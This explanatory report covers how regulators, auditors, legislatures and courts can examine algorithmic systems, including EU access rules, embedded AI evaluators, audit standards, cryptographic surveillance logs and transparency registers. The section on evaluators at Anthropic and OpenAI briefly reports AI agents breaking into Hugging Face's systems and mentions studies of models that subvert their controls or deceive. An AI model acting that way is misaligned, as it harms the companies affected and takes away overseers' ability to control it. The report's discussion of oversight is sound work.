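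The right to full access covers only the data used to develop the system. To examine the decisions it later makes, authorities can ask suppliers under Article 21 for any automatic logs under their control, and Article 26 requires organisations that use a system to cooperate with authorities. These powers are of little use before 2 December 2027, when the postponed requirements for benefits systems begin. Even then, suppliers of these systems may certify their own compliance, so an inspection by the authority could be the only outside check.

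The European Commission has had its own power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, it can request access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

The Digital Services Act places its strongest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, the Commission and the national coordinator in the country where a company is based can demand the data they need to check compliance, and can make the company explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them. Independent researchers studying risks to society can apply to the coordinator for data that the company does not publish. The coordinator vets them and sends the company a request. The detailed rules for this procedure took effect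 on 29 October 2025.

The company has 15 days to ask the coordinator to change a researcher's request. It can argue only that it does not have the data, or that disclosure would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets, and it must propose an alternative. The coordinator then has another 15 days to decide. Thirty days may therefore pass before the researcher receives any data, which is tolerable for research but would be far too slow for the claimant who lost her benefits for 42 days.

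Article 37 also requires these large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor cannot sell the company other services related to the audit in the 12 months before or after it, and cannot take a fee that depends on the result. After ten years in a row with the same auditor, the company must find another.

In the United States, Illinois SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large developers of the most advanced AI models to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. The law would not cover a benefits agency that only uses a risk score.

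### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A right of access is of little use if the company decides what the examiner may ask and publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently negotiated such terms in public. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

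Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give METR such access. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Its announcement, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, says this is not "employee-like" access.

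| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models subvert controls, and whether anyone could detect it | The scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Material | About the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk teams, without customer data, legally privileged files or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, and many transcripts |
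| Staff | Employees may speak as they would to a colleague | Pre-approved employees; OpenAI must know before serious talks with others | Researchers whom OpenAI makes available |
| Publication | No veto | Two public reports | A public report, with nothing about internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

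OpenAI has kept more control over the questions. It lets METR examine one large training run, in which a model learned from rewards, and METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR had proposed a broader survey. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four projects but objects that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. This is a serious omission because a company can pass every test it has agreed to while breaking a commitment that nobody checked.

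Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during its six weeks. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so the public will at least learn of any refusal. Transluce can also take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The rules on conversations with employees are the weakest part of OpenAI's arrangement. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to the statement or Apollo confirms it another way. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to attest, but a fact known to only one worried engineer could still remain hidden. thezvi thinks employees may also be discouraged from talking because OpenAI earlier fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration.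 Von Arx points out that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

Publication terms have improved within a year. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quoted the company's contracts at the time, which required assessors to get its written approval before publishing. The new agreements replace approval with redaction, and each of the three assessors in the table can say publicly how redactions affected its work or whether they were justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need approval to publish.

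Transluce's exception for internal-only models matters because outsiders cannot test those models independently. Only the board's committee will see the unredacted findings about them. Anthropic withholds model architecture for a different reason. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company fears leaks, since evaluators may also work for competitors, but that it generally tries to share such details when the issue justifies it.

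Money can also weaken an assessor's independence. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but it does use OpenAI's equipment, computing and office space. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered to pay all its outside assessors and never tied payment to results. Such a rule prevents the most direct financial pressure, but an assessor may still hope for another contract. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is close to ordinary consulting, because the main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve the models.

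Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding for evaluators would be better, but it is paying another evaluator itself, the consulting firm Accenture (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years (Anthropic 2026, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*). An evaluator with that much at stake would find it hard to drop a client that withheld information.

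Time limits can defeat an examiner who has good access on paper. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI, over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) uses this episode to criticise the new agreements. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

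If a case file takes 20 minutes to read, three people working six eight-hour days could read 432 of the benefits agency's 2,000 files on checked claims. That is enough for a random sample, but probably not enough to catch one official doing a favour for a friend.

Anthropic's terms come closer to oversight than OpenAI's, mainly because METR can pursue any line of inquiry and discuss it with most people. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot choose its examiner, and the regulator can order the bank to change its practices. METR can publish an alarming report, but Anthropic decides whether to act on it.

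### What algorithm audits can borrow from finance

Investors have long faced a similar problem, because they cannot inspect a company's books themselves. Financial auditing handles this by dividing the work. Managers prepare the accounts, a separate body writes the accounting standards, and an outside auditor checks the accounts against those standards and signs an opinion that investors and lenders rely on. That opinion would be much less trustworthy if managers could write the standards or the auditor prepared the accounts.

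Professional rules also require auditors to gather enough relevant and reliable evidence. A letter sent to the auditor directly by a bank is stronger evidence than a balance the company typed into its own spreadsheet. International standards define two levels of assurance. *Reasonable assurance* means the auditor has done enough work to state that the accounts are properly prepared, though some risk of error remains. *Limited assurance* means the auditor has done less work and states only that nothing came to light to suggest otherwise. Reviewers of algorithms should ask which level they are getting.

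Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, adapt this model. In their "criterion audit", an independent auditor determines whether a system complies with a law or other standard. The auditor first turns its requirements into criteria specific enough that the available evidence clearly shows whether each is met. The system complies only if it meets all of them. Suppose the criteria require that every payment has a log entry, that an officer records reasons before any payment is stopped, and that at least 95 per cent of checks end within 30 days. If the agency meets the first two but finishes only 94.8 per cent of checks in time, it fails the audit.

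The framework also takes four requirements from finance. The audit criteria must be public, so readers can see what the auditor looked for. Auditors must have formal training and accreditation, be independent, and publish at least a limited version of the results. Lam and colleagues consider an auditor independent if it has no contract with the audited organisation, or if strict safeguards apply when that organisation pays the audit fee. Possible safeguards include banning the auditor from selling the organisation other services, making the auditor legally liable for false assurance, and having the government select the auditor. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 already bars auditors of listed companies from selling them most other services.

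Lam and colleagues describe two kinds of audit. In a *direct assessment*, the auditor tests the system. In an *indirect verification*, the operator tests it and the auditor evaluates the operator's procedures and evidence. They prefer indirect verification because it is more efficient for organisations with their own audit teams and because auditors are poor judges of the rigour of their own tests. They accept that direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping.

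The efficiency argument is weak for a system like the benefits agency's, because an examiner can rescore all 100,000 claims in about half a second. The examiner should do so, since an operator who runs the tests can also choose a convenient sample or clean the data in a way that flatters the results. Reviewing the agency's procedures makes more sense for slow work, such as training officers or investigating complaints, but the examiner can still repeat a random part of that work. For example, if the agency's team has reviewed 1,000 case files, the examiner could reread 100 of them without knowing the team's verdicts and see how often their verdicts differ.

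Lam and colleagues all work for or with BABL AI, a company that audits algorithms, so they have a commercial interest in the approach, but they are candid about the industry's problems. Most auditing efforts publish neither their results nor their methods, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients. Most proposed laws give little guidance on audit quality, and Lam and colleagues single out the AI Act for offering none on auditors' independence. The Act does require the certification bodies that assess some high-risk systems to be independent, but that requirement does not cover suppliers that certify themselves. Lam and colleagues also cite the accounting scholar Michael Power's warning about a "regress of mistrust", in which people stop trusting the organisation, rely on its auditor instead, and then need someone to audit the auditor.

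The benefits agency needs both an annual audit against public criteria and a separate examiner who is free to explore the system and question those criteria. The audit gives a definite pass or fail that a court or legislature can use, and its results can be compared from year to year. But the criteria can be wrong, and South Africa's grant agency might have passed an audit whose criteria treated every bank deposit as income.

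### An access agreement for the benefits agency

The regulator should write the agreement, and the benefits act should require the agency to accept it. Otherwise the agency could end the arrangement after a bad report. A short version could read as follows:

1. **Appointment.** The regulator chooses the examiner and pays the fee from public funds. The agency may object within ten working days on grounds of security or conflict of interest, and the regulator decides. An examiner serves for at most five years and sells the agency nothing else.
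2. **Standing access.** The examiner may at any time read the formula, the software, the log and the case files, and submit invented claims that the log marks as tests.
3. **Questions.** The examiner chooses what to investigate, including matters outside the annual audit criteria.
4. **Staff.** The examiner may speak to any employee in private. The agency may not ask what was said or punish anyone for speaking.
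5. **Replies.** The agency answers within ten working days, or within two if a claimant's payments have stopped. It gives any refusal in writing, with reasons, and the regulator rules on it within five working days.
6. **Confidentiality.** Claimants' data and the formula stay in the agency's building, on its equipment. The log records every file that the examiner opens.
7. **Publication.** The agency sees each report 15 working days before publication and may attach a reply. It cannot delay or veto the report.
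8. **Redaction.** The agency may remove only details that identify a claimant, the weights and cut-off in the formula, and security flaws that it has not yet repaired, for up to 90 days. The report marks each gap and gives the category. The regulator and the courts receive the full text.
9. **Versions.** Every report identifies the commitment to the formula and the root of the log that the examiner used. The agency announces a new formula to the examiner 20 working days before using it.

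The shorter deadline in clause 5 is for people like the claimant whose money the agency withheld for six weeks. If she complains to the examiner in the first week and the agency refuses to answer, the regulator rules within seven working days of the refusal, while a decision in her favour can still help her pay the rent.

Clause 8 will cause the most argument. Suppose the examiner finds that recent address changes explain most of the gap between groups A and B. If the report includes this finding, cheats will learn to avoid changing their address. Clause 8 doesn't allow the agency to remove it, because the name of an input is neither a weight nor a cut-off. The regulator could extend the clause to cover the names of inputs, but the agency could then hide the cause of any discrimination from the people it affects. It would be better to let the examiner decide, after hearing from the agency,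 whether to name the input or report only that a single input explains most of the gap.

Reading 300 randomly chosen files at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours, or a little over six working days for two people. After this routine work, the examiner can spend most of their time on questions that come up during the examination.

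## Reporting to legislatures and the public when details are secret

Members of the legislature can't open any case file they choose, as an examiner based at the benefits agency can, but they seldom need to. They need reliable totals, and they also need distributions, because even if checks take 20 days on average, 100 people could have waited more than 30. Someone also has to tell legislators that the risk score exists, since they won't ask for figures about a practice they have never heard of.

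The agency could report a good deal without revealing its formula. Suppose inspectors found fraud in 414 of the 1,600 claims that the score picked and in 20 of the 400 picked at random. The legislature learns that the agency caught 434 frauds and carried out 1,566 checks that found none. If the other 98,400 claims had the same 5 per cent fraud rate as the random sample, about 4,900 frauds went undetected, though with only 400 random checks the true figure could be between about 2,800 and 7,000. Cheats could work out from this estimate that the agency catches roughly one in twelve of them, so a committee might prefer to hear it in private.

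The agency holds all of these records, so it can count them. Counting is harder when hundreds of officials each hold a few secret records and aren't allowed to show them to one another. American federal judges face this problem when they approve electronic surveillance.

### Judge Smith's cover sheet

Under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, American police and prosecutors can demand a user's data from a technology company, often with a judge's order. The judge may seal the order, which keeps it out of the public record, and forbid the company to tell the user, because a suspect who learned of the order could destroy evidence. Google received 27,850 such requests in 2016, covering 57,392 accounts, and Microsoft received 9,907, covering 24,288 users. The companies published these numbers voluntarily. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018)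 describes them as some of the only public figures on the scale of the practice.

Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge who handled these requests, described the consequences in two law review articles. Courts forget about sealed orders, so temporary seals become permanent. Hardly anyone appeals, because the user doesn't know about the order, the company saves money by complying, and an agency whose request is denied may not want to risk a precedent that makes surveillance harder. Judges therefore get almost no guidance from higher courts, and Congress cannot tell how much surveillance its law permits.

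Smith proposed that every sealed order should have a public cover sheet stating the kind of data sought, the suspected crime, how long the order would be sealed and why. Anyone could count the sheets and ask for an order once its seal expired. The scheme would be cheap to run and easy to understand. But criminals could also read the sheets, and a sheet could not show whether the police later asked the company for more than the judge had allowed.

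### Proving that a request matches a sealed order

Frankle and colleagues designed a cryptographic version of the cover sheet, built around a public append-only log:

1. A judge who signs an order posts a commitment to it, together with at least the date on which the seal expires.
2. The law enforcement agency sends its request to the company. It also posts a commitment to the request and a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches an order.
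3. The company checks the judge's signature and the agency's commitment. It then hands over the data and posts its own commitment and proof.
4. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the court for the order and check the text against the judge's commitment.

Suppose the order concerns one email address. The judge and the agency each commit to the address with a different random value, so the two commitments look unrelated. The agency proves that both contain the same address. To do this it needs the judge's random value, which the judge can include in the sealed order.

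This kind of proof reveals which order the agency relied on, and so which judge signed it and when. If that discloses too much, the agency can prove that its request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders without identifying which one. In a district with little crime, merely learning that a local judge approved some surveillance could alert a gang, so a regional court could post the commitment instead.

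Each proof is 287 bytes. In tests, the agency's part of the work took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and checking a proof took at most about a third of a second. These proofs need a one-time secret setup. Frankle and colleagues suggest that the Supreme Court, the courts' administrative office and other reputable bodies run it jointly, which is safe if at least one of them destroys its part of the secret.

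The design would have hindered a Brooklyn prosecutor whom police arrested in 2016. According to the *New York Times* report that Frankle and colleagues cite, the prosecutor forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. A forged order has no judge's commitment behind it, so the prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof.

The proofs that Frankle and colleagues built only test whether two values are equal. If a judge allows access to one month of emails and the agency asks for a year, a proof that compares only the email address would still pass. They mention richer comparisons as a possible extension. Their system also makes misconduct visible but doesn't block it, unlike Kroll's earlier design for enforcing warrants, so someone still has to act on what it reveals.

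### Adding up numbers that nobody may see

The log shows how many orders exist, but not how many involved drugs or went to Google. Judges can use multiparty computation to calculate those totals without revealing their individual counts.

Suppose three judges signed 5, 12 and 3 orders for data from Google. Each judge splits her number into three *shares* and sends one to each of three courts. She picks the first two shares at random between 0 and 999, and chooses the third so that the last three digits of the three shares' sum give her number.

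| | Share for court X | Share for court Y | Share for court Z | Last three digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with 5 orders | 412 | 877 | 716 | 005 |
| Judge with 12 orders | 130 | 655 | 227 | 012 |
| Judge with 3 orders | 908 | 341 | 754 | 003 |
| Last three digits of the column total | 450 | 873 | 697 | 020 |

Each court adds up the shares in its own column and announces only the result. The three results add up to 2,020, and the last three digits give the number of orders the judges signed between them, which is 20. If courts X and Y pooled the shares the first judge sent them, 412 and 877, her number could still be anything from 0 to 999, depending on the share she sent to court Z. All three courts would have to collude to learn it.

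Frankle and colleagues first had every judge take a full part in the computation, so each judge had to exchange messages with every other. With 300 judges, there were 44,850 pairs, and computing a total took nearly eight minutes. If one judge went offline, everyone else had to wait.

Their better version follows the hierarchy of the federal courts. Each judge splits her number into twelve shares, sends one to each of the twelve regional courts of appeals, and can then go offline. The twelve courts, which form only 66 pairs, compute the total. This took under 20 seconds for 1,000 judges, slightly more than the roughly 900 federal judges in the country. The figure leaves out the time judges would need to send their shares, and the team simulated everyone on a single machine with random data. Even if a real network were a hundred times slower, the courts could still produce a yearly report.

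A legislature would want to know how orders are distributed among judges, which a total doesn't show. If 100 judges signed 1,000 orders, each may have signed ten, or one judge may have signed 901 and the others one each. The courts can therefore compute how many judges signed more than ten orders, or how many orders lasted longer than 90 days. Comparing a hidden number with a limit takes several rounds of messages, so this is much slower than addition. With the hierarchy, a computation covering nearly 250 judges took about as long as one covering 35 without it, and the large tests ran for tens of minutes.

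Multiparty computation hides the inputs but not what people can infer from the result. If the courts publish a total for twelve judges and another for eleven of them, anyone can subtract one from the other and learn the twelfth judge's number. Frankle and colleagues also warn against publishing totals too often, since a reader could connect a small rise with an investigation that began that week.

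The method also doesn't stop a judge from entering a wrong number. The design assumes that courts follow the procedure but may be curious about one another's cases. The log provides a partial check, because the total number of orders that judges report should equal the number of commitments they posted. Checking a breakdown by crime would also require each judge to prove that her figures came from the orders she had committed to.

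The benefits agency doesn't need any of this for its own 2,000 checks, but it would if the legislature wanted to know how many people a dozen agencies had investigated in total and each agency considered its own number too sensitive to show the others.

### Events that nobody logs

Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot make the log match what people do, so they rely partly on the participants to watch each other. If the police send a request without logging it, the company will notice and can tell the judge, and the police will notice if the company hands over data without logging it. But if the police and the company conspire, they can keep the whole exchange off the log, and no proof will fail because the proofs cover only what is logged.

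In this case, the proposed fallback is the courts. When a prosecutor brings the data to trial as evidence, the judge should ask for the matching log entries. That would deter police who need the data for a conviction. It would do little about surveillance that never leads to a trial, or that only helps the police find other evidence.

The system seems to have remained a proposal. MIT's project page doesn't mention any court using it, but universities often stop updating such pages, so this is weak evidence. Frankle and colleagues also suggest using the design for clinical trials, classified spending and the secret court that oversees national security surveillance.

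### Billions of statements in a European database

A legislature can ask for far more than totals when an operator can safely describe each decision in public. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes or hides a post or suspends an account must give the user a "statement of reasons" and send a copy, without personal data, to a public database. The European Commission launched the database in September 2023, according to *Automated Transparency* (2024), an early study of its contents.

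In September 2026 the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days. Platforms had marked 43 per cent of the decisions as fully automated. Readers can learn little about free speech from these totals, because a few marketplaces file most of the statements. Google Shopping removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month, according to the independent site *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly*.

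The European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out the format for statements that platforms submit to its database. A platform chooses one of 16 categories, such as scams or self-harm, and states whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. It also describes the facts in its own words, in up to 5,000 characters. The database rejects a statement with a missing field or an answer that is not on the list. The database cannot detect false answers, and outsiders cannot either, because the entries don't identify the post or the user.

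Platforms must also publish regular reports with totals. On 1 July 2025 the Commission changed the database's categories to match a new standard template for these reports. The Commission says in *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity* that the shared categories make it possible to check the reports and the database against each other.

Researchers at Italy's National Research Council and the University of Pisa compared 630 million database entries from the second half of 2025 with the eight largest social media platforms' own reports for the same months (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*). The table's two columns, which should match, show how often six of the platforms acted on their own initiative against content that broke their terms.

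| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

The comparison cannot show which figure is right. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams prepare the two figures. X received the lowest possible mark for its database entries and one of the highest for its report. The law requires platforms to file statements "without undue delay", but X filed almost none for the first 56 days and filed half of its later ones a month or more after the decision. In nearly all of its 218,000 statements, X described the content as synthetic media. It also reported in them that it had made the decision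 without automation on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

Some of the disagreement comes from unclear definitions. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no database entries as fully automated. If software made a decision but a person could have intervened, one team may count it as fully automated and another as partly automated. Trujillo and colleagues recommend precise definitions, automatic checks on every report before publication, and a hash of each file so that a platform cannot replace it unnoticed.

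The reports also show why legislators should be careful about which statistic they ask for, since accuracy alone can be falsely reassuring. YouTube reported that its automated moderation of users' content had an accuracy of 98.9 per cent and a *recall* of 0.15 per cent. Recall is the share of rule-breaking content that the software catches, so unless YouTube made a mistake, its software missed nearly all of it. The accuracy is probably high because almost everything people post is harmless, so software that never flagged anything would also score well.

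Comparing a report with outside figures can expose errors with little effort. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. When Trujillo and colleagues added all the country's businesses and a typical month's foreign tourists to the number of residents, YouTube's figure was still 65 per cent too high.

### Britain's register of algorithmic tools

A list of decisions is of little use to someone who doesn't know that an agency uses software to decide. The British government therefore asks for a public record for each tool. It published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021 and announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use it. The UK government's *Algorithmic transparency template* (2021) has one sheet in simple language for the public and eight more for specialists such as journalists and researchers.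 Departments email the completed template to a central team, which publishes it.

The rule took time to have an effect. The government had published 59 records by May 2025, 53 of them in the previous 12 months, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). In the Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story*, the official in charge of the rollout says that departments did not send in records just because somebody had agreed to it in a meeting, so her team had to plan how to persuade them. The total had reached 125 by spring 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*.

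The government describes this as full coverage of its departments, but there are some large exceptions. According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, by December 2025 departments had published records for every tool within the rules that they had identified by March 2025. That leaves out tools they adopted later or failed to identify, as well as arm's-length bodies, which are public bodies that work at some distance from ministers. These bodies are supposed to follow, and a minister's answer from February 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), describes a phased rollout. The standard also covers only tools that significantly influence decisions or deal directly with the public.

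The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also lets departments withhold information that would harm law enforcement or someone's commercial interests, or that would let people game a process. The benefits agency could reasonably use the last exemption to hide the weights in its formula, but it would have a much weaker case for hiding that it scores claims at all.

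While the standard was still a pilot, members of the House of Lords asked for a compulsory register, with possible penalties for bodies that failed to comply, as Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI* reports. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that people are still often unaware of AI that affects their rights, which is the problem the peers wanted to solve.

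### Silence from Australian agencies

Australia has no such register, but its Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to publish how they make decisions that affect the public. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) checked whether they do. Its staff searched for laws that let a computer program make official decisions and found 64, covering 23 agencies. They then looked through each agency's website as a member of the public might.

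Only four of 23 agencies (17 per cent) disclosed that they used automated decisions, according to OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. Nine mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they used them, and ten didn't mention them. None had published a policy on their use. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* names the four as the tax office, Services Australia and the departments of health and veterans' affairs.

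The 17 per cent figure may understate disclosure among agencies that actually automate decisions. A law may allow an agency to automate decisions without the agency ever doing so, and OAIC did not ask the agencies whether they did. From news articles and other outside sources, it found two more that probably used automation. The disclosure rate is 67 per cent if only those two and the four that disclosed automation use it, and 17 per cent if all 23 agencies do. An outsider cannot narrow this range, just as job seekers in New York could not tell whether an employer without a published bias audit was breaking the law.

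A true statement about AI can mislead. IDM reports that one of the silent agencies announced that it did not use AI without human oversight, while its online portal calculated fees automatically. The calculation was probably too simple to count as AI. The same is probably true of the arithmetic behind Robodebt, the Australian scheme that averaged welfare recipients' incomes to claim back supposed overpayments. A royal commission found that the method broke social security law. A register limited to AI could have left Robodebt out, and OAIC now recommends that agencies disclose every type of automated decision, including those made by simple calculators.

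Australia has separately required agencies to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025, but many of the statements are hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). From 10 December 2026, organisations under the Privacy Act will also have to state in their privacy policies which significant decisions a computer program makes or substantially shapes, and what personal information it uses, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

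### Choosing the form, the checks and the meaning of silence

| | One entry covers | Who can check it | What a missing entry may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance log (proposed by Frankle and colleagues) | One order, request or reply | Anyone can check the proofs | No surveillance, or police and a company that conspired |
| EU database | One moderation decision | Software checks the format, and researchers compare totals | No decision, or a platform that did not file |
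| British records | One tool | Readers who know the tool | No tool, an exemption, or a body that the rollout has not reached |
| Australian websites | Whatever the agency chooses | The Commissioner, from public sources | No automation, or automation that nobody disclosed |

A legislature can add up answers only if they come from a fixed list, but no list covers every case. In more than three-quarters of their statements in the EU database, Facebook and Instagram gave the type of content as "other", and Trujillo and colleagues found that all of these concerned accounts, which the list doesn't include. The most common violation across the whole database is also a catch-all, "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". A good form has fixed fields for everything legislators will want to total, and a short text box beside each "other". Whoever runs the register should read those boxes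 once a year and add an option for any answer that keeps coming up. Longer free text is useful for explaining why an agency adopted a tool, but somebody has to check it for personal data and secrets before publication.

Software can easily check the format of an entry, so there is little excuse for accepting a report with blank fields. Finding factual errors requires a second source. The EU's reports and database can be checked against each other, though both come from the platform. An agency with a committed log can provide stronger evidence by proving in zero knowledge that the log contains exactly 2,000 checks and that inspectors found fraud in 434 of them, which ensures that the reported totals match the entries.

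Receipts like the benefits agency's would expose missing entries. If X had to give each user the identifier of the statement about her post, she could check that it was in the database. X took 20.9 million actions on its own initiative without filing a statement, so even if only one user in 10,000 had checked, about 2,000 would have found the statement missing.

When agencies don't disclose whether they automate decisions, the easiest remedy is to require an answer. A legislature can list agencies from its own statutes, as OAIC did, and require each one to state every year whether a computer program made or shaped any of its decisions. A "no" is then a signed official statement that an auditor can compare with the agency's software contracts. OAIC came close to this in its first recommendation, which was that every authorised agency publish whether it uses automation.

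Tools too sensitive to describe publicly can have a sealed entry. The department completes the whole form, gives it to a parliamentary committee or an auditor with security clearance, and publishes only a cryptographic commitment to it, the department's name and the ground for secrecy. The public would learn, for example, that the interior ministry has four tools it will not describe. If one caused a scandal three years later, the committee could check whether the ministry had rewritten the form.

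## Presenting technical evidence in court

A public register of sealed tools does little to help the claimant who went without her benefits for six weeks. Suppose she sues the agency, arguing that someone there singled her out and that the delay was unlawful. Her lawyer asks for the facts the agency used, her score, the officer's notes, and the formula and cut-off in force at the time. The agency hands over everything except the formula and cut-off, which it says cheats could exploit. The judge has to decide how much of the formula the claimant may see, and whether the agency's computer evidence is reliable enough to use.

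### The explanation a person is owed

A similar dispute led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score indicated very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

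In October 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation inadequate. Dun & Bradstreet told CK nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, refused to do so. CK then went to another court, in Vienna, which appointed an expert. The expert thought CK needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought Dun & Bradstreet should list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court asked the EU's judges whether the law required Dun & Bradstreet to disclose this much.

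The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that people subject to an automated decision have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must provide the explanation even if its system is complicated. The judges suggested that a national court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which tells a person how much different data would have changed the result.

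The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied people access to information whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The court did not specify how valuable a secret must be to outweigh a person's need to know. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the national court must still decide the dispute.

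The ruling would help the claimant if her agency were in the EU, the score in effect decided who was checked, and no valid national law restricted her right. Suppose she scored 23 against the cut-off of 20, with two missing payslips at 4 points each and five recent address changes at 3 points each. The agency could tell her that it would not have picked her claim if one fewer payslip had been missing, which would have lowered her score to 19, or if she had changed address three times instead of five, which would have lowered it to 17. She could then dispute the missing payslips, because she may have sent one that the agency lost.

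This explanation reveals part of the formula, and anyone who collected a few hundred such letters could closely estimate the relative weights. The judge could let the claimant's lawyer see the explanation but forbid the lawyer to share it. EU law already allows a similar restriction in lawsuits over stolen trade secrets. A judge can limit access to documents and hearings to a small group that includes at least one person from each side and their lawyers.

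An operator can also choose a counterfactual that suits it. The agency might mention the address changes but leave out the payslip, because mentioning it would draw attention to the agency's own filing. The judge should therefore ask for the smallest change to each fact that would have altered the result.

The Vienna court's main worry was that people could not tell whether an explanation was true. Dun & Bradstreet could have partly addressed this worry with a zero-knowledge proof, because "equal weighting" is an exact statement about a formula. If the company had published a commitment to the formula, it could have proved that the weights were equal, and that the formula produced CK's score from her data, without revealing the formula or anyone else's score. CK would still have needed an explanation in plain words, because a valid proof would not have shown why she failed.

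### Proving a point without revealing a secret

In *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022) argue that conflicts of this kind occur throughout the law. They use the term "verification dilemma" for cases where someone has to prove a fact but the usual proof exposes far more than that fact. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the five authors, helped to invent zero-knowledge proofs in 1985.

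Bamberger and colleagues open with a 2018 lawsuit. TargetSmart, a data company that works for Democratic campaigns, disclosed program code, client information and contracts while negotiating with an investment firm, to show what its business was worth. According to TargetSmart's complaint, the firm represented TargetSmart's chief competitor and leaked the material. A confidentiality agreement covered the disclosure, but Bamberger and colleagues point out that such an agreement only lets the injured company seek damages afterwards, and that those damages are hard to prove.

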